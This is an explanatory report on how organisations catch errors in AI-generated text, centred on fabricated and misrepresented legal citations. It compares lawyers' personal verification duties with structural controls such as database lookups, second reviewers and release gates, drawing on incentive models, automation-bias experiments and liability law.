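# Individual Verification Duties and Structural Controls for Catching AI Errors

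## Two ways to catch an AI's mistakes

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft letters, program code and court filings, and some of what they write is wrong. An organisation that uses their output can catch these mistakes in two ways. It can make a named person responsible for checking the output, or it can organise the work so that errors are found no matter who is on duty. A court brief, the written argument that a party files with a judge, illustrates the difference.

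Suppose a lawyer asks a model to draft a brief, and the draft cites twenty earlier decisions. Eighteen of the citations are correct. One is to a case that does not exist. The other gives the right reference for a real case, but the judges in that case never laid down the rule it is cited for.

Under the first approach, the lawyer checks the twenty citations and signs the brief. In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (as reproduced by Counsel Stack) requires at least one attorney to sign every paper in their own name, and an attorney who presents a paper to the court vouches for it to the best of their knowledge. If the invented case reaches the judge, the judge can impose a sanction (a penalty such as a fine, a reprimand or removal from the case), as a federal court in New York did in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). The lawyer still decides how to check, and the signed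 brief looks the same whether they looked up all twenty cases or looked up three and trusted the rest.

Under the second approach, the firm's filing system blocks the brief until two checks are complete. Software looks up each citation in a database of decisions and flags the invented case, even if the drafting lawyer was tired or careless. A second lawyer, who had no part in the draft, opens the other nineteen decisions and compares them with what the brief says about them. The misused case is less certain to be caught, because it passes the database check and only the second lawyer's reading can reveal the error.

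### The two approaches defined

An individual verification duty is a rule that makes a named person answerable for checking AI output before anyone uses it. A structural control is an arrangement of tools, roles or workflow meant to catch errors without relying on one person's diligence. The main structural controls are these:

- An automated source check compares each citation or quotation with a database and flags whatever it cannot match.
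- A second reviewer, someone other than the drafter, examines the output before it leaves the organisation.
- A release gate blocks filing or publication until the required checks are on record.
- A limit on volume caps how much output one person has to check, so that haste does not turn the check into a formality.
- Incident reporting collects errors and near misses, so that the organisation can find causes that recur and remove them.

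Incident reporting protects later briefs but does nothing for the one that has already gone wrong. Limiting volume doesn't catch errors by itself either, but it gives the person checking enough time to catch some.

A useful test for telling the two approaches apart is whether anything could still stop an error from reaching the court if the person responsible for the brief did no checking. If nothing could, the organisation is relying on a duty alone. The distinction is not between people and machines, since a second reviewer is also a person and can be as careless as the first.

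### Automation bias

Under either approach, a person may still have to decide whether to believe a machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), people follow a machine's wrong advice because they overlook signs of a problem or because they think the machine's judgement is better than their own. A general preference for mental shortcuts makes both more likely.

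The psychologist Linda Skitka, in *Automation*, a report on research with NASA, distinguished two kinds of mistake that result. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. The second lawyer makes this error by not opening the misused decision because the firm's software raised no alarm. A commission error is following the aid's wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. The lawyer would make this error if the software reported a genuine decision as missing because its database lacked it, and the lawyer struck it from the brief despite having a printed copy on the desk.

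In both examples, the misleading aid is the firm's own checking software. A structural control can therefore weaken the human check that follows it, and a firm that adds a database lookup may find that its lawyers read less carefully. A lawyer who works alone under a duty to verify has a similar problem, because the model itself is the aid. Replacing the second lawyer with another AI system does not by itself solve the problem. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests whether language models that audit software for security flaws rely too heavily on reassuring results from their own analysis tools.

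### Five kinds of citation error

How much a check can catch depends on what is wrong with the citation. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) combined their own search with other public collections and identified more than 1,000 court filings with citations that AI had made up. The Princeton researchers used filings and court orders to develop a taxonomy of five errors.

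| Error | What is wrong | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | The citation leads to no real case | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which a plaintiff without a lawyer cited in Nevada | Database lookup |
| Name mismatch | The name and the reference belong to different cases | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a reference that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Database lookup |
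| Wrong page | The case is right, but the cited page does not support the point | A brief gives page 511 for a passage on page 514 (a constructed example) | The decision, with its official page numbers |
| Misquotation | The quoted words do not appear in the decision | A plaintiff in Colorado attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* a sentence that is not in it | The text of the decision |
| Misrepresented content | The decision does not support the claim | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a requirement in defamation cases that the decision does not discuss | The text of the decision, and a judgement about what it means |

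The division in the last column comes from Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a shorter account of the same work. A lookup checks whether the reference leads to a case and whether that case bears the name in the brief. It can expose a fabricated citation, meaning a reference to a case or publication that does not exist, but not a misrepresented authority, which is a real source cited for something it does not say. To catch that, a person or program has to read the decision. Programs can do part of this reading. In the test that Liu and colleagues built, OpenAI's GPT-5 with search tools reached 84.4% recall (the share of the errors present that a checker finds) over all five kinds of error.

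Lookup has its own weakness, because a case missing from a database may still exist. The free American databases are incomplete, and many of their texts lack the official page numbers, so a person without a subscription to a commercial service may be unable to confirm a valid citation. Canada has a single free database, CanLII, with decisions from all its courts, and Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian ruling that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". The duty to check is nominally much the same in the two countries, but how hard it is to fulfil depends on the available databases, which no individual lawyer controls.

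A lawyer's duty covers all five errors in the taxonomy, because the lawyer is responsible for every citation, whatever is wrong with it. A database lookup covers two of them, but it consistently checks for those two in every brief that passes through it.

### Reason's person approach and system approach

The disagreement is older than AI. The psychologist James Reason contrasted two ways of thinking about hospital mistakes in *Human error* (2000), an article for the medical journal *BMJ*. The person approach attributes a mistake to the forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness of the nurse or surgeon who made it. Its remedies are aimed at the individual and include warning posters, more written procedures, retraining, discipline and the threat of a lawsuit. The system approach assumes that people will err even in the best organisations, so investigators look for the conditions that provoked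 the mistake and the reasons the defences failed to stop it.

Reason pictured those defences as slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice keep opening, closing and shifting, and harm follows when holes in every slice briefly line up. The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, such as a lawyer at the firm skipping the lookup on a Friday evening. Latent conditions are weaknesses that earlier decisions created, such as a partner's choice, months before, to double the number of filings without hiring anyone. Latent conditions can go unnoticed for years, but managers can also find and repair them before anything goes wrong, which is much harder to do with a single lapse like the lawyer's.

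Reason firmly favoured the system approach. He argued that most unsafe acts are not egregious, citing aviation maintenance, where about 90% of quality lapses were judged blameless. If that is typical, punishment can prevent few errors. The same circumstances also tend to provoke the same error in different people, so disciplining one person leaves the cause in place for the next. And an organisation learns about these causes only if staff report their mistakes, which they are unlikely to do unless they trust that an honest report will not be held against them.

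Reason granted that the person approach has some appeal because people seem free to choose between safe and unsafe conduct, blame is emotionally satisfying, and it suits managers to separate an employee's act from the institution's responsibility. There is more to be said for it, since the 90% figure comes from one line of work, and a lawyer who never opens the cases in a brief may be much more to blame than a mechanic who misreads a worn label. Reason's models of the system approach were nuclear aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres, which researchers studied because they had so few accidents. These cases show that an organisation can use the system approach and be very safe, but they don't show how much of the safety came from the approach, because there was no comparison with similar organisations that relied on blame. A later review, *Patient safety in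 dentistry*, says the Swiss cheese model is still valid but notes that understanding of the subject has developed since.

An individual verification duty also differs from the person approach. The person approach is mainly a view about why errors happen and what to do about the people who make them, whereas a verification duty assigns a task beforehand. A firm can accept everything Reason wrote and still put one named lawyer in charge of each brief, as one layer of defense among several. Reason himself counted surgeons, pilots and control room operators among the defensive layers. He also did not want to abolish blame, since he held that a reporting culture needs a shared understanding of the line between blameless and blameworthy conduct.

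### Duties that fall on managers

A duty can fall on a manager instead of the person who checks, and require that manager to build controls. Rule 11 has moved partway in this direction. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that under an older version of the rule the sanction fell on the individual lawyer who signed, not on the law firm. In *Business Guides* (1991), the Court called the signer's responsibility "personal, nondelegable". Under the current rule, a court will ordinarily hold the firm jointly responsible as well. This gives the partners who may have to pay a reason to buy the lookup software and find time for a second reader.

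Advice to law firms mixes the approaches similarly. In *Verify, Guide, Train*, Robinson, Dickens and Gershenfeld (2026), lawyers at White & Case, hold that the burden of checking remains on the individual lawyer. They also want firms to adopt written protocols, require staff to tell supervising lawyers when they have used AI, train everyone regularly and collect periodic certifications of proper use. Such a certification is an individual duty within a firm-wide procedure. A lawyer who signs a brief without checking it can just as easily sign the certification. If a supervisor samples the certified briefs and looks up the cited cases, the firm has added a second reviewer.

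Individual duties and structural controls combine readily, and each provides something the other needs. A release gate needs someone with the authority to block a release when a deadline is near. A lawyer with a duty to check needs time and access to the court decisions, which are usually the firm's responsibility to provide.

### What it means for a check to scale

A way of checking scales if it goes on catching errors at a tolerable cost as models produce more text, make fewer mistakes and argue more persuasively. A simple ratio helps to keep these three changes apart. Let *e* be the share of citations that are wrong, *r* the checker's recall, and *c* the cost of checking one citation. Then

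errors caught per unit of cost = *e* × *r* / *c*.

A checker's hours are usually fixed, so as output grows, some citations go unchecked or each gets less attention, and *r* falls. Volume does not appear in the ratio itself, and it would not matter if a firm could hire checkers in step with its output. Volume can also come with a higher *c*. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations into each document and drew them from more obscure cases, which take longer to verify. They also expect cheaper drafting to increase the number of filings. Software handles volume better than a person does, though GPT-5 still needed 15.3 steps on average to check one short excerpt.

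Rising quality lowers *e*, which hurts every method. In the same study, Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting tasks to eight successive default models of the free ChatGPT service. The early GPT-3.5 models made up about 25% of their citations, so a checker who misses nothing would have to look up about four to find one invented case. The best GPT-4o version of 2024 made up 1.23%, or one in 81, and the later GPT-5.1 made up 6.57%, or one in 15. Quality did not rise steadily across these models, but the strongest current models have done far better on a related task. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 statute sections it cited from memory, while some weaker models invented about a fifth of theirs. Few people will stay attentive through thousands of correct citations to find one bad one. A database lookup can check whether every cited source exists,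 but a model that has stopped inventing sources may still misdescribe real ones, and these figures do not count such errors. Someone has to read the source to find them, so *c* is highest where the remaining mistakes are likely to be.

Checking can be worthwhile even when the ratio is low, because a single missed error can lose a case. A high ratio doesn't make checking adequate, since a lookup that removes every invented case with little effort still misses every misrepresented authority. Judging a check therefore requires both the ratio and the recall for each kind of error.

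Persuasiveness affects *r*. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments on influence, AI-generated content can be as effective as content written by people. A lookup works the same however persuasive the argument around a citation is, but a human reader may find a well-argued misreading of a case natural and feel no need to open the decision. A second reader who starts from the same brief may pass over the same citation for the same reason. The firm would then have two checks, but the second would not be independent, because its misses would have the same causes as those of the first.

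## What models of incentives and error detection predict

A lawyer with a duty to verify a brief still decides how much to check. Economists treat that decision as a comparison of costs. In the simplest case, the lawyer cares only about money and must either check the whole brief or file it unread.

### The private incentive to check

Let *q* be the chance that the brief contains an error, *v* the chance that checking finds it, *d* the chance that someone later exposes an error the lawyer did not find, and *S* the penalty that follows. Checking costs the lawyer *c*, which here covers the whole brief and not a single citation. A lawyer who files without checking expects to lose *q* × *d* × *S*. A lawyer who checks pays *c* and still expects to lose *q* × (1 − *v*) × *d* × *S*, because some errors survive the check. Checking is therefore the cheaper course when

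*c* < *q* × *v* × *d* × *S*.

Suppose a check takes $200 worth of the lawyer's time and catches 90% of errors. The judge or the opposing lawyer exposes half of the errors that get through, and the penalty is $5,000. If the model leaves an error in 30% of briefs, checking saves an expected 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $675 in penalties per brief, so the lawyer checks. If a better model leaves an error in only 3% of briefs, the expected saving drops to $67.50 and the lawyer does not check, although the rule and the penalty have not changed. The lawyer stops checking when *q*, the share of briefs with an error, falls below about 8.9%.

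A court could raise the penalty to keep pace, but the penalty would have to exceed about $14,800 at an error rate of 3% and about $148,000 at 0.3%. More frequent exposure would also help, but *d* cannot rise above 1. Subtler errors push the required penalty higher still, because they raise *c* and lower both *v* and *d*. For instance, an opposing lawyer who does not open a misused decision will never expose the error.

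Skipping the check is sometimes the right decision. If an undetected error would cost the client $2,000, then at an error rate of 3% the check saves the client only 0.03 × 0.9 × $2,000 = $54 on average, less than the $200 it costs. If the error would cost the client $50,000, the check saves the client $1,350 on average but still saves the lawyer only $67.50. The duty fails in the second case because the harm to the client is far larger than the penalty the lawyer can expect to pay.

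### Keeping people checking when errors are rare

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that paying for accuracy runs into the same difficulty as punishing mistakes. In its model, a worker receives AI output that is wrong with probability *p* and chooses how much effort to spend on correcting it. The employer sees only whether the final answers are right. If pay rises in proportion to the number of right answers and the worker is indifferent to risk, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort is at least a constant divided by *p*, so this minimum doubles each time the error rate halves.

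More elaborate pay schemes have the same problem. Random spot checks, bonuses for a high overall score and rewards for agreeing with other workers all depend on accuracy, and a worker who copies a very good model is right almost as often as one who works hard. Yin and colleagues show that for pay rules of this kind in general, the required payment still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The minimum they prove for this wider class grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*p*, so an elaborate scheme might cost considerably less than a simple one.

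Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose earlier result this work generalises, call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's summary of their research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational manager may respond by delaying a better system, accepting its occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. A system with predictable weaknesses is easier to oversee. If the errors in the 3% example all fell in a recognisable tenth of the briefs, *q* would be 30% for those briefs, and the lawyer would have reason to check only those.

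Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant errors by replacing the AI's output with a known mistake in a small random share of tasks, and pay a bonus to workers who correct them. Workers cannot tell which tasks these are, so they have a reason to check all of them. This incentive depends on the bonus and the share of planted errors, so it does not weaken as the AI improves. In the lawyer's case, a planted error in one draft out of twenty and a $5,000 bonus for finding it would make checking worth 0.05 × 0.9 × $5,000 = $225, more than its $200 cost. The firm would also pay an average of $225 per brief in bonuses. The scheme works only if planted errors resemble natural ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest altering real outputs or reusing past mistakes that people have already corrected. A law firm would also need a release gate to remove any planted citation the lawyer missed.

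An employer can also reward the checking itself. In a simulation in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a reward proportional to how closely workers scrutinised AI output widened the range of workers who chose to verify it. The reward mattered most for workers who were moderately good at checking but had little reason of their own to do it. To use this scheme, the employer must be able to observe scrutiny, a condition Sykes had already identified as crucial in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, a 1984 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. If an employer can cheaply see whether a worker took care, an order backed by the threat of dismissal is enough, and the penalty can be small because it is certain. A firm sure to notice a skipped check would need a penalty only slightly above $200, whatever the error rate. A filing system that records which decisions the lawyer opened comes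 close to letting the firm observe care, although it does not record how attentively the lawyer read them.

Giving people authority over decisions may also make them more attentive. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes a model by the economist Susan Athey, which implies that an organisation may do well to leave people in charge even where the AI would decide better, because people with authority have more reason to inform themselves. In doing so, the organisation gives up some of the AI's better decisions.

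### What the inequality leaves out

Lawyers care about more than fines. Pride in careful work adds a benefit to checking that does not shrink with the error rate, and in the 3% example a benefit of only $132.50 per brief would be enough to make the lawyer resume checking. Lawyers lose reputation only if an error comes to light, so that loss belongs in *S* with the fine, and both carry less weight when errors are rare. In the 3% example, the lawyer would need to stand to lose about $9,800 of future business on top of the $5,000 penalty, which is a plausible loss for a practising lawyer. At 0.3%, the required loss of business is about $143,000. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models reputation in a market where sellers of AI output deal with customers repeatedly, and sellers who place more value on future business verify more.

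Overconfident lawyers can neglect the duty even when the penalty is large enough to make checking worthwhile, because they act on the error rate they believe in. A lawyer who thinks the model errs in 3% of briefs when the true figure is 30% will skip a check that was worth $675. Conversely, a lawyer who has just heard about a colleague's sanction may overestimate the risk and check more than the inequality justifies. A more basic objection, which Sykes raised in a footnote, is that in many activities the risk comes mainly from momentary carelessness, not from a calculated decision to ignore the rules. The inequality does not describe someone who forgets to check, because that person never weighs *c* at all.

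How much these omissions matter is mostly unknown. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) notes that money improves performance in ordinary workplaces, but that the effect of incentives on people working with AI remains largely unexplored. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes a recruiting experiment by Dell'Acqua that fits the prediction that people make less effort when the AI is better. The direction of the effect therefore deserves more trust than any particular threshold, such as 8.9% for when lawyers stop checking.

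### How much a second checker adds

If the first lawyer may not check carefully, the obvious remedy is to add a second checker. Suppose each checker misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second catches 80% of the errors the first missed, and 4% of all errors (0.2 × 0.2) get past both.

Now suppose that the second checker simply adopts the first one's verdict half the time. Of the errors the first checker missed, the second misses half by copying, and a fifth of the other half by their own oversight, which comes to 60%. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of all errors, three times as many as before. More generally, if the checkers miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ and the second follows the first a fraction *f* of the time, the share that both miss is

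*m*₁ × [*f* + (1 − *f*) × *m*₂].

The same arithmetic applies to two pilots in a cockpit. A third checker who follows the second in the same way would lower the share to 7.2%, which is still higher than with two people who work independently.

Checkers can miss the same errors even if they don't copy each other. Suppose half of all errors are easy and everyone catches them, while each checker misses 40% of the hard half. Each checker then misses 20% of all errors, but two checkers would both miss 8%, rather than the 4% expected if their misses were independent, because the same errors are hard for both. In the extreme case, such as running the same database lookup twice, the second check adds nothing.

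The second checker also changes the first one's incentives. Suppose the lawyer who checks because the error rate is 30% is joined by a reviewer who always checks and finds 80% of the errors that arrive. Only a fifth of the lawyer's errors now reach the court, so the chance of exposure there falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the value of checking falls from $675 to $135, and the lawyer stops checking. The lawyer working alone would have missed 10% of errors, but the reviewer, now the only person checking, misses 20%, so the firm's briefs get worse. The firm can fix this by recording whose errors the reviewer finds. Even an internal penalty of $1,000 for each one would raise the value of checking to $351, enough for the first lawyer to resume checking.

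### How a good checker can erode human skill

So far the lawyer's ability to find errors, *v*, has been a fixed number. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) treats it as something an organisation must pay to maintain, and examines how it changes when the automated checker improves.

Their model starts from the evidence available to a reviewer. Some of it is plain to anyone, some comes from the reviewer's trained skill, and some comes from an automated checker. The strengths of the three add up. If the organisation allows false alarms on 5% of sound work, the chance of detecting an error in their numerical illustration is

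detection = Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *G*) − 1.645),

where *K* is human skill, *G* is the checker's contribution, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability. When the checker fails, *G* drops to zero.

Each extra unit of evidence helps less than the last, so when *G* is large, the reviewer's skill adds little while the checker is working. But maintaining that skill takes resources. In the illustration, 15% of it fades each period unless practice or training replaces it, and practice means doing by hand what the machine would do faster. An organisation that weighs these resources against the errors avoided will cut back on practice and training when it acquires a better checker. The table shows where Gan and Gan's three simulated organisations end up after a long period without interruptions, and what happens when the checker then stops working.

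| Automated checker | Routine work kept as practice | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Gan and Gan describe these figures as "simulated model outcomes, not measured failure rates", and they chose the parameters for illustration instead of estimating them from data. The formula shows why the organisation with the best checker lets its staff's skill decline. Their skill level is 0.48, compared with 5.12 in the organisation with the weakest checker. Raising it to 5.12 would increase detection from 99.3% to about 99.9% on an ordinary day, and from 21.5% to 75.0% on the rare days when the checker fails.

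The organisation in this model foresees the loss of skill and bears the full harm of every missed error. With a stronger checker, it misses 8.8% of errors over the long run, compared with 15.0% with the weakest checker. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether one cares about average performance or performance during the worst weeks. Requiring that staff always be able to find at least half of the errors unaided would raise the organisation's costs by about 15%.

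Promising to retrain people after a failure is a poor substitute for maintaining their skill beforehand. If training takes four periods to have an effect and 10% of skill fades in each, the organisation must start with 1.372 times the skill it needs to avoid a shortfall before the new training helps. An easier stopgap is for reviewers to flag more work. If they accept false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the detection rate at the moment of failure rises from 21.5% to 50.6%, but they also hold up many correct briefs.

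The result does not always hold, because some tools make expertise more valuable by giving skilled people more benefit. A better checker of this kind need not reduce the incentive to train. Exercises can also replace lost practice if they teach the same skill. Gan and Gan also warn that evidence from apparently separate checks cannot be added up when the checks share the same errors, as when a reviewer and an AI system rely on the same faulty reference work. They cite declines in unaided performance in colonoscopy and aviation as consistent with the model, but acknowledge that none of this evidence isolates the mechanism.

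Under an individual duty, motivation and ability can therefore decline together. If the lawyer's *v* fell from 0.9 to 0.215, the value of checking at an error rate of 30% would fall from $675 to about $161, below the $200 cost. The lawyer would stop checking even though the briefs contained errors just as often. These calculations also assume that someone has noticed the failure, but a citation database can stop covering one court's decisions without any warning.

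### Whether the firm or the lawyer should pay

An organisation's willingness to maintain skill also depends on how much of the harm it bears. In Gan and Gan's model, when the organisation with the intermediate checker bears only 30% of the harm, the share of errors it finds at the onset of a failure falls from 50% to 23%. The law can change how much of the harm an organisation bears through vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for its employees' wrongs whether or not the employer was at fault.

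The economic case for the rule begins with the employee's ability to pay. The penalty needed to make checking worthwhile rises as models improve. It reached $148,000 when errors fell to 0.3% of briefs, which was more than many junior lawyers could pay. A penalty larger than everything a person owns deters no more than one that takes it all. Sykes showed that an employee who cannot pay in full takes too little care, and that under purely personal liability the employer has little reason to ask for more. If the employee could pay in full and bargaining cost nothing, the choice of rule would hardly matter, because employer and employee could shift the cost between them by contract.

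A firm is often also the party that can prevent the error most cheaply. Kraakman's (1998) literature survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, lists several reasons. A firm may know the risks better than its employees, can reorganise their work, and may judge their conduct more accurately than a court. It can also identify who made a mistake when an outsider cannot, or reduce mistakes through training even if it never identifies who made them.

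Schneyer (1991), in *Professional Discipline for Law Firms*, applied similar reasoning to legal ethics, where American disciplinary agencies had only pursued individuals. Lawyers in large firms work in teams, so it is hard to tell who made a mistake. In 1989 the firm Fried, Frank accidentally filed a document that revealed a client's confidential name, and the person responsible was never publicly identified. Schneyer thought a firm's procedures might matter as much as its lawyers' values, but that maintaining them was every partner's business "and sometimes, as a result, no one's". In another case, a judge declined to order the firm Lord, Bissell & Brook to change its procedures after a securities violation, trusting it to do so voluntarily. According to Schneyer, it did not, and a similar matter later ended in a $24 million settlement. These cases illustrate the problem, but they are not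 evidence of how often sanctions on firms would have prevented it.

The main objection to firm liability is that it makes individual lawyers less careful. If the firm pays four fifths of the $5,000 penalty, checking is worth only $135 to the lawyer facing a 30% error rate, who then stops checking. A firm could try to recover the money from the lawyer, but Sykes cites evidence that employers very rarely do. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Pavelic & LeFlore*. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that a lawyer who knows they will bear the whole sanction has more reason to take care, and that the rule's message was that filing a paper is "not a 'team effort' but in the last analysis yours alone". Justice Marshall replied in dissent that individual and firm accountability are compatible, and that lawyers may be more careful when their carelessness can cost their firm as well.

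In June 2001, the American Bar Association's ethics commission dropped a proposal to discipline law firms because it concluded that the rules work best when directed at the individual lawyer, according to Emanuel's *ABA Commission Rejects Law Firm Discipline*. New York already had a rule that required firms to supervise their lawyers' work. Law Journal Newsletters' *From Moral Partners to a Moral Firm* (2007) gives a non-financial version of the objection. Lawyers who leave decisions to the firm tend to assume that it will take care of the ethics too, and a firm has no conscience to replace theirs. This is a plausible argument about professional culture, but not a measurement of it.

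The objection is strongest when the firm cannot see whether its lawyers are checking. Sykes found that when an employer can easily observe care, it can insist on it while bearing the financial risk itself, and nothing is lost. A database lookup leaves a record, so firm liability works well for invented cases. It is much harder to observe whether a lawyer thought carefully about what a decision means, so a personal stake remains valuable there. Firms also have limited power to punish careless employees, since the harshest punishment is usually dismissal. Kraakman reports a proposal by the economists Polinsky and Shavell to keep separate public sanctions for employees when the possible harm is very large.

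Firm liability also creates some bad incentives. Arlen and MacLeod (2005), in *Beyond Master-Servant*, point out that employers are liable for employees but generally not for independent contractors, which encourages them to use contractors who could not pay a judgment and to avoid directly controlling those contractors' work. A firm that sent its citation checks to freelancers might reduce its liability but lose influence over how they check.

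Monitoring can also backfire. A log of skipped checks helps a firm prevent errors, but it also gives an opponent evidence that the firm's lawyers were careless, so a firm that pays for every proven lapse may prefer not to keep a log. Under the mixed rules Kraakman describes, the firm bears some liability for every error, which gives it a reason to reorganise its work, and more if it failed to monitor properly. If the added liability is large enough, a firm with an honest log is better off than a firm with none.

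## Experiments that make individuals responsible for checking

If penalties or bonuses motivate people to check, people who face them should catch more errors than people who don't. Psychologists have tested this prediction since the 1990s, first on students and pilots in flight simulators and more recently on people who use language models. In a typical experiment, the researchers plant errors in a machine's advice, give some participants a stake in being right, and count how often each group follows the bad advice.

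### What an automated aid does to attention

Early researchers first had to find out whether people with an automated aid miss things they would notice without one. In the baseline study, from Skitka's late-1990s NASA report, eighty undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

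The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told the students who had the aid that it could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

These students failed to respond to an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid missed. Students without an aid got no prompt either, but they missed an average of only 0.18 of the same six. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed an average of 3.92 out of six. One student followed none of them, and 23.1% followed all six. Students could have caught the mistake each time by looking at another part of the same screen, so checking would have taken almost no effort.

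The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. Their advantage came from the 88 events that the aid handled properly, on which they made 83.03 correct responses and the unaided students made 71.85. An employer who looked only at the totals would keep the aid, which would probably be the right decision.

In a questionnaire after the flights, the students guessed on average that the aid had announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were correct. The true figure was 94% for both. They underrated the aid and still followed it, so overrating it does not explain their errors. But students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Only 39 people filled in the questionnaire, and someone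 who had followed the aid throughout might well describe it that way in hindsight. Still, the correlations suggested that giving the responsibility back to users might reduce errors.

### Accountability in the early experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this remedy by making students accountable for different things, meaning that the students expected to have to justify what they did. Automation bias fell among those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In a master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) cites the experiment as evidence that accountability reduces both omission and commission errors.

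What people are held accountable for should matter a good deal. A student whom the experimenter judges on speed does best by pressing whatever button the aid recommends. A law firm that counts the briefs filed each week gives its lawyers much the same incentive, even if its rules also hold them responsible for every citation.

In *Automation Bias*, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on airline pilots' performance. The pilots, who flew highly automated aircraft, completed simulated flights that contained opportunities for both kinds of error. When the researchers then looked at how accountable the pilots said they felt, they found that those who had internalised a sense of accountability checked the automation more.

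The second result does not show that feeling accountable makes pilots check their instruments, because the experimenters assigned the demand for accountability but not the feeling. Conscientiousness may lead a pilot both to feel accountable and to check, and a pilot who has just caught a fault may feel more accountable when a researcher asks about it. The researchers also made this comparison only after seeing that the planned one had failed. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported less automation bias in two groups of participants, but again among people who "perceived themselves as accountable". The same four researchers wrote both papers, so they may share some data.

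The first result also doesn't show that accountability has no effect on pilots, since an experiment can miss a modest effect. Pilots could plausibly differ from students because of what they already have at stake. A student who takes part for course credit has nothing at stake unless the experimenter creates it. Airline pilots already answer to their employer and the regulator, and they are on board if something goes wrong, so a researcher's request to justify their decisions may add very little. If so, a new verification duty should have the most effect on people who were not yet answerable to anyone, and the least on someone like a lawyer whose licence was at risk before the firm wrote its AI policy. This is a conjecture, because the experiments did not compare the two groups directly.

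A later experiment with students favours accountability, at least when the aid is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 undergraduates identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. If the four combinations of accountability and reliability were equally large, each had only 13 students. An aid that is wrong 40% of the time also constantly reminds accountable people to look for themselves, and they would not get these constant reminders from a model that seldom errs.

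According to Wilkins, the researcher in these early studies was in the room and posed as an authority figure. People comply more when an authority figure is present, but most lawyers check citations alone, so Wilkins ran an experiment without one. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in their scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions.

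This is weak evidence for a verification duty. The game did not involve catching a machine's mistakes, and only three of the eleven measures showed significant differences. People who think that nobody is recording anything may play more carelessly than usual, which would exaggerate the effect of the interview. Wilkins adds that nobody knows how long accountability lasts once an experimenter has induced it, since most of the experiments were short. This matters because a lawyer has to keep checking for years.

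### Being told to check, and being told what goes wrong

Many organisations do less than these experimenters did and only tell staff that a person remains responsible for the final decision. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested such a statement on people choosing among job applicants with a dashboard that displayed an AI's recommendations. One group read general information about the system, another read that it could make errors, and a third read about their own responsibility for the decision. The researchers also varied how far the dashboard condensed the data, and they measured how intensively participants verified the recommendations.

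Participants who verified more chose more suitable applicants. Kupfer and colleagues had expected participants to verify more after reading about either errors or their own responsibility, but only those who had read about errors verified more than the group given general information.

An experiment in Skitka's NASA report, with 144 students, supports the same conclusion. It used the flight task again but varied the training. Students who learned only that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions. Students who learned that they must check followed 3.31, not a significant improvement. A third group also heard about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, and followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either other group. None of the training reduced omission errors.

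"You must check" is the simplest form of individual verification duty, and it had little effect in this experiment. Wilkins's distinction between responsibility and accountability may partly explain why. Responsibility is an obligation set beforehand, while accountability is a readiness to explain one's actions to others. Kupfer's participants read about responsibility, whereas the students in the 2000 experiment faced accountability. A lawyer who signs a brief has both, because a judge may demand an explanation. An employee who ticks a box marked "reviewed by a human" may have only responsibility, if nobody ever asks what the review involved.

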